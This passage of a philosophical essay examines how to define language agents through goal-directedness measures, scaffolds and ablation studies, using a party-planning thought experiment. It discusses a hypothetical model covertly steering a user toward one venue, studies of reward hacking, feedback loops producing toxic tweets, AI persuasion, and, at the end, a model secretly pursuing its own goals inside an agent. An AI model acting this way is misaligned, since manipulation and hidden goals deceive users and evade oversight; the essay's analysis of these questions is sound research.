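*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to read too much into poor performance. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids with walls, one step at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's "map" of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal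 using a faulty map.

This evidence is suggestive, but some of the agreement could be coincidence, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often than they matched the reconstructed map, and simple attempts to edit the internal activity didn't reliably change what the model did.

In another experiment, the researchers placed a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer relying on behaviour alone might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

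Neither study shows which goals a model would choose for itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let models and people set their own learning goals under the same conditions. People typically learned broadly and progressively, while some models found ways to earn the reward without doing so.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Measures like these produce scores and don't sort systems into agents and non-agents. Several authors think that agency itself is a matter of degree and has more than one dimension. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

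- underspecification, the degree to which the system can achieve a goal that its operators or designers provide without a concrete specification of how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which designers have made or trained it to take decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead.

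The last of these refers to how people designed or trained the system, so the list isn't purely behavioural. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of existing systems, adopts the four characteristics but rewords the last as an ability to solve problems by planning and carrying out the plans step by step. It covers systems that show a combination of the four "to some significant degree", but doesn't set a threshold. In 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI used "agenticness" for a similar scale, the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision.

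A rough rating of four of the party planners on the 2023 list might look like this:

| | Case 1 (plan on request) | Case 2 (fixed workflow) | Case 3 (loop with tools) | Case 6 (steering in a chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Underspecification** | High | Low | High | Unclear |
| **Directness of impact** | Low | High | High | Low |
| **Goal-directedness** | Some | Some | High | High |
| **Long-term planning** | Some | Low | High | Some |

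Only case 3 rates highly throughout. Case 2 has a direct impact because it sends real emails, although its model doesn't control the order of events. Case 6 affects the world only through the user, who still has to book the boathouse. Its first entry is unclear because the definition refers to a goal that operators or designers provide, and nobody told this system to promote the boathouse. A single total would hide these differences, and the right cutoff depends on what the rating is for. For example, the second row would matter most to someone worried about unauthorised emails, and the third to someone worried about manipulation.

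In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose three other dimensions, which they want to keep separate from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences and ways of deciding are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it continues to pursue a goal despite obstacles, changing strategy when the first attempt fails. Case 6 would rate high on goal persistence but low on independent operation, since it stays idle until the user writes.

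Boddy and Joseph offer these dimensions as a starting point and don't claim the three are sufficient. They suggest measuring all three with probes and adjusting them with "agency sliders", which they hope regulators could use. They haven't yet tested the method. Persistence has a simple behavioural test. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed once it reached a certain height, and recorded whether they tried again. Except for the Gemini models, models that had scored higher on goal-directedness were also more inclined to rebuild.

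### Applying the approach to cases 1 and 6

Case 6 seems well suited to a behavioural definition, since the replies favour one outcome over many messages and change when the user hesitates. But the transcript of one conversation doesn't prove that the model is pursuing that outcome. The user may have mentioned the boathouse first, and the model may simply praise whatever the user brings up. An observer could check by starting new conversations in which the user favours the village hall or has no preference. If the replies still lead to the boathouse, the goal of getting the party there predicts them better than a tendency to agree does. MEG could in principle quantify the difference, with the replies as decisions and the user's final booking as the outcome. The blocks test would need more adaptation, because it measures only how well a model pursues a goal that someone has given it.

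The same check would give the same result in case 5, where the model has tools and stored plans but does not use them. A purely behavioural definition therefore treats the two systems alike.

MEG doesn't exclude Case 1, the single call that produces a party plan, though it seems easy to exclude. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example also makes only one decision, and it gets a positive score. Suppose an observer sends the bare model a thousand requests, some for vegetarian guests and some for small gardens, and the menus and seating plans fit the requests. Assuming that the model aims at a successful party would then predict its output much better than assuming it chooses at random, so the model is goal-directed by this measure.

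Agentic behaviour must also extend over several steps and adjust when circumstances change, and this further condition excludes case 1. The model writes its plan and stops, so it can't respond if the garden floods. The exclusion still depends on what counts as a step, because the network produces its plan token by token and an observer could describe the plan as hundreds of small decisions. But all of them follow from the same prompt, and the model receives no new information from outside between the first token and the last. A behavioural definition meant to exclude case 1 should therefore require new information to arrive along the way and affect what the system does next.

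### Thermostats

A common complaint is that behavioural definitions count thermostats as agents. A thermostat acts repeatedly, responds to new information and keeps the room at a certain temperature. It also scores highly on MEG. Suppose it checks the temperature once a minute and always makes the better choice between heating and not heating. It would score the maximum of 0.69 nats each time, or nearly 1,000 nats in a day, whereas the party planner scored 3.7 nats over ten choices.

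One reply is to accept that a thermostat is an agent and deny that this is a problem. If agency comes in degrees and has several dimensions, the thermostat can be perfectly goal-directed and still be a very minor agent, because it makes no plans and its designers specified exactly how it should reach its goal.

Another reply is to change the comparison. MEG tests whether a goal predicts behaviour better than random choice does, but an observer of a thermostat can use a better alternative, the rule "heat if the temperature is below 20 degrees". This rule predicts everything the thermostat does, so talk of goals adds nothing. MacDermott and colleagues discuss an earlier method, by Orseau and colleagues (2018), that makes this kind of comparison by estimating whether a system is a goal-directed agent or "just a device". No such short rule seems available for case 6. The user might object to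 the price, the parking or the risk of rain, and someone who assumes that the replies are aimed at the boathouse can predict the general direction of each reply, if not its wording.

The second reply seems better because it explains why people find the thermostat a silly example. But it makes agency depend on what other explanations are available. If researchers found a simple mechanism that predicted all of a model's replies, the model would no longer count as an agent, even though its behaviour had not changed.

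### The observer's frame

That dependence illustrates a more general objection from Abel and colleagues. They argue that every attribution of agency is relative to the observer's choices, which they call a reference frame. One of these choices, which changes to count as adaptation, is especially difficult for language models. In case 6 the replies change with every message from the user, which looks like adaptation. But an observer could equally describe the network as a fixed function that doesn't adapt, because its weights never change and the same transcript always produces the same probabilities.

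Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar problem about goals. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a player who wants to win a tennis match might also want to win it by a certain margin. These descriptions predict the same behaviour in many situations. Looking inside the system may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying each network's task. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system and isn't objective.

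The observer does have to make choices, as the objection says, but this doesn't make every verdict arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and police can still enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Researchers can likewise agree on a frame before they test a system, and their verdicts can then be wrong within that frame. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest one way to choose, based on Dennett, by preferring the frame that predicts or explains the most.

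Experiments can settle some disputes about goals too. Perhaps the system in case 6 is promoting waterside venues in general. An observer could test this by having the user mention a restaurant by the lake. If the replies support the restaurant just as warmly, "somewhere by the water" is the better description of the goal. Tests cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test, and a description that works in one set of situations may fail in another. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the methods only in suitable settings.

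### Sampling and choosing

The remaining objection is that a language model doesn't choose anything, whatever its behaviour looks like. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a system can be morally responsible for an action only if it can commit itself to that action. This requires states that mean something to the system itself and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Keshet compares language models to a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading means that the thermometer is broken, not that it has made a mistake.

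A program samples each token from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, which may look like a choice between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. He makes no exception for models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

Someone could accept all of this and keep a behavioural definition, under which case 6 counts as pursuing an outcome and the question of blame is left open. Keshet grants that the intentional stance is useful for prediction, and denies only that it shows real commitment. MEG doesn't depend on the source of the probabilities either. A planner that picks the free venue 90% of the time scores 0.37 whether it deliberates or a program draws from a distribution weighted nine to one. Even without a random draw, if a developer had the program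 always take the most probable token, the replies in case 6 could still lead the user to the boathouse.

One premise of Keshet's argument is also out of date. He writes that developers train models to predict the next token in human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage, but developers now commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can give a model a tendency to reach certain outcomes, although those outcomes may still mean nothing to the model.

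Others see a closer link between prediction and real agency. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously should accept that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one. The paper gives inconsistent responses to different users or prompts as an example of evidence against agency. If the system in case 6 promoted the boathouse to one user and the village hall to the next, with no discernible pattern, there would be little reason to think it had a lasting preference for either.

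## Requiring both a scaffold and agentic use of it

The chat window in case 6 pursues an outcome without a scaffold, and a planner that only makes remarks about parties has a scaffold but pursues nothing. A combined definition excludes both. It counts a system as a language agent if

1. the system has a scaffold around a language model,
2. it pursues a goal over several steps and adjusts when circumstances change, and
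3. the pursuit runs through the scaffold, so that the memory, plans or tools make a difference to what the system does next.

Fowler explicitly states a two-condition definition of this kind in a footnote to *Scaffolded LLMs*. He says a language agent has a scaffold that facilitates agentic behaviour and uses that scaffold to behave agentically. Splitting his second condition makes it easier to see why a system fails. The planner that makes remarks about parties fails because it has no goal, whereas case 5 has a goal but doesn't pursue it through the scaffold. Fowler credits his terminology to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, but their definition doesn't list use of the scaffold as a separate requirement.

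Fowler's version is also stricter in that it excludes systems that use the scaffold in an unintended way. In a comment under *Scaffolded LLMs*, he imagines a system whose memory database is too small, so it starts storing information in a second database meant for logs. This system meets the three conditions above because it pursues its goal through the scaffold, but Fowler wouldn't call it a language agent.

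### Definitions that come close

Several better-known definitions contain parts of the combined definition. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) defines a language model agent as a system in which the model "can call on different resources to realise its goals". For example, such a system might call a tool, evaluate the result, and then take the next step. The definition includes both resources and goals, but the word "can" means that the model only has to be able to use the resources. Lazar counted the ChatGPT and Bing Chat of the time as rudimentary examples. ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code, so it would seem to qualify even in a conversation where it did neither.

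Simon Willison, a software developer, collected 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal doesn't have to come from a user, since in some systems one model sets goals for another. Willison doesn't require a separate memory, because the record of earlier steps already serves as short-term memory.

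His wording connects the tools to the goal, which is close to the third condition. But he explains the goal mainly as a sign that the loop will eventually stop, which is a weak requirement. A program that has a model look up the weather ten times and then stops would satisfy it without pursuing anything.

Under the combined definition, the system can pursue a goal that a user has typed in and doesn't need to form its own. Willison denies that AI agents can form their own goals, and Raemon notes in *AI "Agent" Scaffolds* that such systems don't obviously have goals of their own.

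Authors also disagree about whether the scaffold is sufficient. According to Hugging Face, a model becomes an agent once someone wraps it in scaffolding and a harness. Reid and colleagues consider these necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, because the model must also be good at planning, using tools and responding to the results. Developers increasingly train models for this, using reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. But Reid and colleagues are describing competent agents, and a system can use its scaffold incompetently. The three-part definition is therefore a reconstruction, and its closest source is Fowler's footnote.

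### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems". Code written in advance controls the steps in a workflow, while the model controls them in an agent. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed.

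The guide describes five kinds of workflow, and some leave the model little control. In prompt chaining, each call works on the output of the previous one, as in case 2. In routing, a model sorts the inputs, so a guest's question about parking goes to one prompt and a question about allergies to another. In parallelisation, several calls run at the same time, for example to check the same invitation and vote on it.

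Other workflows are harder to tell apart from agents. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model divides the task into subtasks that were not specified beforehand and delegates them to other models. A model that divides the planning of a party into venue, food and music has largely decided what the system will do, even though a programmer chose to include an orchestrator. In the evaluator-optimiser pattern, one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* notes that many real systems mix scripted steps with steps that a model chooses.

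The combined definition puts the boundary in a slightly different place. Suppose an evaluator-optimiser program revises an invitation until the evaluating model approves it. The program receives no outside information, so it can't adjust to changed circumstances. If the developer also feeds in the guests' replies, and the program's next drafts propose a later start because several guests work until six, it might qualify as a language agent. Code would still fix the order of the calls, as it fixes much of the order in Smallville, but the replies would change what the system does to get more guests to the party.

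Anthropic's distinction leaves out how persistently a system pursues a goal. A model might have full control over its tools and still give up after one search. Another guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, comes closer to the goal condition by adding that agents recover from errors and persist until they complete the goal.

### Having a scaffold and using it

"Uses its scaffold" can mean that a system is able to use its scaffold, tends to use it or is using it now. The table compares four versions of the planner in case 3, all with the same tools.

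| Party planner | Has a scaffold | Able to use it | Disposed to use it | Using it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a venue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle overnight, and will resume when a venue replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could check the calendar, but always guesses the date | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Runs on a model too weak to write a valid tool call | Yes | No | No | No |

If only current use counts, the planner stops being a language agent whenever it is idle, even if it is just waiting for an answer, and becomes one again when it resumes work. This is a poor way to classify systems, although current use is what matters to an investigator who wants to know how a particular email came to be sent.

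If having the scaffold is enough, the third condition adds nothing to the first. Lazar's "can" suggests that ability is sufficient, so the planner that always guesses the date would count. Models do sometimes underuse their tools, as in the block-building tests by Everitt and colleagues.

A dispositional reading seems best for classifying systems. It includes the idle planner, because a reply from a venue would make it act again, and excludes the planner that guesses. But dispositions depend on circumstances. A planner might open the calendar only when the user mentions a date, or in only six out of ten runs. Anyone who applies this reading therefore has to specify the tasks and conditions. A brief failure of the email service shouldn't count against the planner, since it would use the service if it were working.

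### Removing parts of the scaffold

To find out whether a system has such a disposition, researchers can remove part of the scaffold and see whether the system's behaviour changes. This is called ablation. If *v*(*S*) is the average result over many runs with a set of components *S*, the effect of a component *i* is

effect of *i* = *v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)

For the party planner, a suitable result to measure would be whether it finds another venue after the first one cancels. If it succeeds in 85 of 100 runs with its stored plans and in 40 of 100 without them, the plans probably contribute to its pursuit of the goal. Both sets of runs need to use the same model, task and timing of the cancellation, or something else could explain the difference.

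An early example is the ablation that Park and colleagues carried out on the characters of Smallville in 2023. After two days of game time, they interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of other people. They compared the full program with versions that had no access to reflections, then none to reflections or plans, and finally none to any stored memories. Human workers also watched replays of the characters' lives and wrote answers in their voices. A hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores:

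| Source of the answers | Believability score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

The memories clearly affected the answers. Without observations, a character named Abigail denied knowing an acquaintance whom she could otherwise describe. Without reflections, Maria didn't know what to give a friend for his birthday, but with them she suggested books about composing music, based on his interests. The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the full program and the version without memories, but those standard deviations measure uncertainty about the scores, not the spread of the evaluators' opinions, so the gap isn't comparable to an ordinary effect size.

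The study provides less evidence on whether the characters pursued goals through their memories. The researchers removed access to components only for the interviews, after the characters had lived through both days with every component in place. They chose this approach because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare, and they expected it to understate the differences between versions. As a result, they did not test whether Isabella would still have held her party without a stored plan. They also removed the components in a fixed order and never removed plans alone.

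Researchers can also test the text in a prompt directly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, had models write plans for stacking blocks and for trips. They then blanked out part of the prompt and calculated how much less likely each step of the plan became:

influence = *P*(step | full prompt) − *P*(step | prompt with a part blanked out)

Both probabilities are also conditional on the earlier steps of the plan. A score near zero means the step hardly depended on the missing text. The constraints, such as the rules for moving blocks, scored below 25 for every model tested, on a scale where 100 would mean that a part of the prompt dominated the plan. The question, which contained the goal, had less influence as the plans grew longer. With ordinary prompting, none of these 2024 models succeeded on more than 20% of the travel tasks, so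 the figures may not apply to current models. The method would still suit case 4, where an investigator could blank out the stored sentence about three quotes and check whether a second request for a quote became less likely.

Testing components one at a time can mislead if they affect each other. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) therefore tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Most of the components were short instructions in the prompt. The main experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 100 questions that each required facts from several sources, and allowed it at most four steps per question. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct one.

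Combinations with tools averaged 0.204, compared with 0.043 for those without. Over ten repetitions, tools alone scored 0.233, and adding the other four components lowered the score to 0.177. On school maths problems, which the study ran only once, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection. It solved 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone.

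Ming Liu summarised each component's contribution with a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the change in score when a component is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the five components. The values on the question-answering task were +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. They add up to about 0.16, the difference in score between the full system and the bare model in that run.

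A component's average effect can hide opposite effects in different systems. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to a system with planning, tools and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Such reversals are a reason to test combinations, though the evidence for this one is weak. The system that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 when Ming Liu repeated the test ten times, and none of the twenty largest reversals was individually statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

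The large effect of tools is also partly due to the tool instructions, which included the command for submitting an answer. Systems without tools lacked that command. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398, so the additional instructions made almost no difference. This doesn't show that capable models ignore stored goals and plans, because "memory" in this study was an instruction to keep track of information, which is very different from the store in case 4. Four steps also leave little time for a memory to become useful.

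### Applying the definition to cases 2, 3 and 4

Case 2, the program that writes and sends invitations, has a scaffold, and ablation would show that its parts matter. Without the guest list, every invitation would be generic. But the program keeps sending invitations after the venue has cancelled, so it fails the second condition because it doesn't adjust in pursuit of a successful party. Ablation can show that a goal is pursued through the scaffold only if the system is pursuing a goal.

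In case 3, the loop with tools, it is almost trivial to show that the scaffold matters, because a planner without email can't write to a venue. A more informative test keeps the tools but changes their results, so that the calendar shows a venue as free in half the runs and booked in the other half. If the planner books the venue when it is free and looks elsewhere when it is not, the information from its tools guides what it does next. Case 3 then meets all three conditions, even though it has no separate file of goals.

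Case 4 adds stored beliefs, goals and plans, which an investigator can test in the same way. For example, deleting the sentence about three quotes might lead the planner to book after the first quote. But suppose a developer has trained the model to collect three quotes whatever the store contains. Deleting the sentence would change nothing, and the planner would still request quotes by email and compare the replies. It would remain a language agent on the combined definition, because part of the scaffold still affects what it does. The case would be more of a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, which depends on the stored sentences affecting the planner's behaviour.

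### Parts that can replace each other

Ablation can miss a component that the system uses if another can take over. Imagine that the date of the party is in both the planner's memory and its calendar. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the planner can find the date in the other. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that the planner needs neither.

The model's weights can also supply information that is missing from the task description. When Xie and colleagues removed the descriptions of the rules from the block-stacking task, Llama 3.1 70B went from solving 38.8% of the problems to 9.8%. A smaller Llama model that they had trained on example solutions fell only from 48.4% to 45.8%, and a trained Qwen model stayed at 45.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that training had stored the rules in the models' weights.

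Removing several components together solves part of the problem. With both the memory and the calendar removed, the planner would lose track of the date. However, the number of tests rises quickly because *n* components have 2*ⁿ* combinations, so five components require 32 tests and ten require 1,024. Removing a rule from a network's weights is also harder than removing one from a file.

Changing a component is often a better way to test whether an agent uses it than removing it. If an investigator changes the party's date to Sunday in the planner's memory but leaves it as Saturday in the calendar, the planner's next email may show which of the two it relies on. If the investigator had deleted the memory instead, the planner could have switched to the calendar unnoticed. Changing the date works only when the two copies can conflict. A planner that detects the conflict may ask the user about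 it, but even then the stored date has affected what the planner does.

### Better results without more agency

Another objection is that ablation studies usually measure performance rather than agency. A spellchecker would improve the party planner's emails without making the planner more of an agent. The human workers in the Smallville study were agents, but evaluators found their answers less believable than those of the full program. Ming Liu's question-answering scores don't measure persistence or adaptation either.

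The objection applies more to the choice of measure than to ablation itself. An investigator can remove a component and measure how often the planner still tries again after a setback, or use MEG to measure how well the goal still predicts the planner's behaviour. Removing the spellchecker should then have no effect, while removing a store of plans might have a large one.

A component can also influence how a system pursues a goal while making the results worse. When Xie and colleagues gave their trained Llama model a memory that restated the rules, the memory influenced its plans, and its success rate fell from 48.4% to 36.8%. Similarly, a party planner that follows a bad stored plan is still using its scaffold, though badly, so a poor result doesn't show that the scaffold is unused. Equal scores with and without the scaffold don't show this either, since the planner could choose the same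 venue through different steps.

### How much use is enough

Any threshold for how much a system must use its scaffold seems arbitrary. The stored plans might affect half of the planner's actions, or one in fifty. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* suggests an extreme standard by defining scaffolded agents in general as entities that achieve their goals "only by relying on" machinery that isn't their own. A planner that could also achieve its goals by chatting to the user might fail this standard, however often it used its tools. At the other extreme, a single tool call in a thousand runs would be enough.

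Statistical significance can't settle the matter, because a large enough study could detect even a trivial effect. With 100 runs for each version of a planner, a difference between success rates of 50% and 55% could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 runs each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the same difference becomes very clear, even though the planner's use of its scaffold hasn't changed.

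It is better to report the size of the effect and the test conditions, and to draw a line only when a decision requires one. The line can then depend on the decision. Someone who wants to predict the planner's actions from its stored plans needs those plans to guide nearly everything it does. For someone deciding whether to give the planner access to a bank account, even rare use of the payment tool could matter.

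## Systems that act agentically without using their scaffold

In case 5, the system steers the user towards the boathouse without using its tools or its stored goals and plans. In case 6, the same model does this through a plain chat window. A definition that counted only case 5 as a language agent would distinguish the cases by equipment that contributes nothing to the steering.

### An argument from unused equipment

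This complaint amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. The two systems run on the same model and give the same replies to the same messages.
2. They differ only in equipment that has no effect on what they do.
3. A difference that has no effect on what two systems do can't make one of them a language agent and the other not.

So either both systems are language agents or neither is. This argument counts against any definition that lists a scaffold and agentic behaviour as two unconnected requirements, because case 5 meets both and case 6 meets only one. It also counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definition, if a stored sentence's role is whatever the developer designed it to be. It does not count against the combined definition, which requires a system to use its scaffold to pursue its goals.

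Real systems would rarely give exactly the same replies. If the program in case 5 adds tool descriptions and stored plans to every prompt, the model's input differs from that in case 6, which likely shifts its output probabilities a little. But the argument only requires the steering to be equally strong and to take a similar course. An investigator could check this by running both systems through the same set of conversations.

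The premise that the equipment has no effect is more doubtful. It is true of the conversation so far, but suppose the user gives in and writes "Fine, book it." The system in case 5 might then email the boathouse, while the one in case 6 could only offer to draft an email. The premise would hold without exception only if the equipment went unused whatever the user wrote.

People sometimes classify things by parts that aren't in use. A boat with an outboard motor is a motorboat even while its owner rows it, apparently because the owner could start the motor. If the motor had rusted solid, "motorboat" would describe only how the boat was built. Similarly, if the planner's tools would work on request, there is a reason to separate case 5 from case 6, but it is a difference in what the systems would do. If the tools would stay idle in all circumstances, the argument succeeds.

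### Verdicts on case 5

One option is to deny that case 5 is an agent. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes AI agents as systems in which a language model can observe and interact with an environment and has explicit instructions to pursue a goal there. Nobody instructed either system to promote the boathouse, so on this description the steering doesn't make them agents. (Case 5 might still qualify because of its stored task of organising a party, which is unrelated to the steering.) The best reason for this verdict is that anyone can look up a system's instructions instead of guessing at its aims.

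The best objection is that the steering still needs an explanation. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) points out that if a human produced outputs like a language model's, we would take them to be acting for reasons, and asks whether the same goes for the models. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) answer that it does to some extent. Models sometimes use new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain if they have beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. On that view, case 5 is an agent if the goal of getting the party to the boathouse explains its replies, in new conversations as well as old ones.

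Another verdict is that case 5 is an agent but not a language agent. This treats cases 5 and 6 alike and reserves "language agent" for systems whose stored goals and tools help to explain what they do. Case 5 looks like a language agent to anyone who reads its code, but its stored goals misrepresent what it is pursuing, so it needs a safety review. The main drawback of this verdict is that a safety team that reviewed only language agents would skip case 5. The team could avoid this by reviewing every system that has a scaffold, whether or not it counts as a language agent.

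A third possibility is that case 5 is a language agent by disposition, because it would use its tools in other circumstances. This verdict is consistent with counting the planner as a language agent while it is idle overnight. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also considers models' dispositions to act, along with their internal representations. But a disposition to use tools for one goal is little evidence of a disposition to use them for another. The planner might email a venue whenever the user asks, and still conduct its campaign for the boathouse entirely through chat.

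Finally, case 5 might contain two agents, the planner described by the stored goals and the model inside it. The best reason to think so is that a single set of goals predicts the system's behaviour badly. Someone who read "Get three quotes before booking" in the store would expect neutral comparisons, but the replies criticise every venue except one. However, the stored goals have no effect in case 5, so the planner isn't doing anything. Conflicting tendencies also don't normally show that there are two agents, since a person who draws up a budget and ignores it is still one person. The case for two agents would be more convincing if the program were emailing three venues for quotes while the chat replies talked the user out of two of them, though it would still be unclear whether the second agent was the network or a character it was playing.

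The system seems best described as an agent but not a language agent in its steering, while the dispositional verdict may be right about its bookings. This means a system can be a language agent in pursuing one goal but not another. That is a little cumbersome, but it fits the way ablation works, since each test measures how removing a component affects one particular result.

### Influence through text alone

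Cases 5 and 6 are harder to dismiss if a system that only chats can achieve a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI system.

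Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the remaining experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

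The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

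In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The fading matters less for the party, because the user only has to stay persuaded until the boathouse is booked.

The researchers set the models' goals in the prompt, so the study shows what models can achieve through text, not what they would promote on their own. It still weakens one reason for dismissing cases 5 and 6, that a system without tools has to act through a person, because that person may well do what it suggests. The results also suggest that limiting the length of replies would weaken the steering in case 5, whereas removing the calendar and email account would not affect it.

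### The transcript as a scaffold

However, case 6 may involve scaffolding, because the chat window sends the transcript back to the model with every new message. The prompt grows as it does in a loop with tools, but with the user's messages in place of tool results. Suppose the user mentions early on that her grandmother uses a wheelchair, and twenty messages later a reply praises the boathouse's ramp. The early message can affect the later reply only if something sends it to the model again. On this view, case 6 has a small scaffold and uses it, and all agentic behaviour over several turns depends on some scaffolding.

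Feeding a model's outputs back to it can change what it does. Pan studied feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect the world and the results return to the model as input. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets for a simulated Twitter account, aiming to maximise engagement. Over repeated rounds of feedback, without any retraining, its tweets became more engaging and also more toxic, even when the prompt told it to avoid toxic tweets. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the set-up involved more than a chat window, but a user's objections could provide similar feedback in case 6.

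The model might keep steering without the transcript. If training has given it a preference for the boathouse, it might recommend the boathouse in answer to each new message, with no record of earlier ones. But it couldn't avoid repeating itself or return to an objection from ten messages before. The transcript therefore helps the model adapt how it promotes the boathouse, even if the preference comes from its weights.

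Counting the transcript as a scaffold would resolve the puzzle about idle equipment, because cases 5 and 6 would both use a scaffold and so be language agents under the combined definition. But that definition would then exclude hardly anything that a behavioural definition includes, since almost any pursuit of a goal over several turns depends on something that keeps a record of earlier turns.

Whatever resends the conversation to the model doesn't have to be software. The user could keep the conversation in a notebook and type all of it into a bare model each time, and the steering would be the same. Calling a person with a notebook a scaffold would stretch the term a long way. It seems more useful to reserve "scaffold" for software that does more than repeat the conversation, for instance by offering tools, storing goals separately or calling the model when the user hasn't written anything.

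This is a choice about terminology, and some cases will be borderline. A chat application that summarises old messages to save space already determines which parts of the history reach the model. If it also saved notes about the user for later conversations, it would have a simple form of memory.

The table shows how the choice affects the two cases.

| What the definition requires | Case 5 | Case 6 |
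|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences that the developer designed as goals and beliefs | Language agent | Not a language agent |
| Stored sentences that actually work as goals and beliefs | Not a language agent | Not a language agent |
| A scaffold and agentic behaviour, with no link between them | Language agent | Not a language agent |
| Agentic use of a scaffold, not counting the transcript | Not a language agent | Not a language agent |
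| Agentic use of a scaffold, counting the transcript | Language agent | Language agent |

### Whether a model could pursue its own goals inside a language agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a more worrying relative of case 5. They imagine a language agent built on a future model called GPT-10, which has unexpectedly developed its own goals. Asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might produce a plan that secretly promotes those goals. They think this would be very difficult, for four reasons:

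- Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive the actions of an agent.
- The model has no information about the agent's architecture.
- The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory.
- Anything stored in that memory would be readable, and so not secret.

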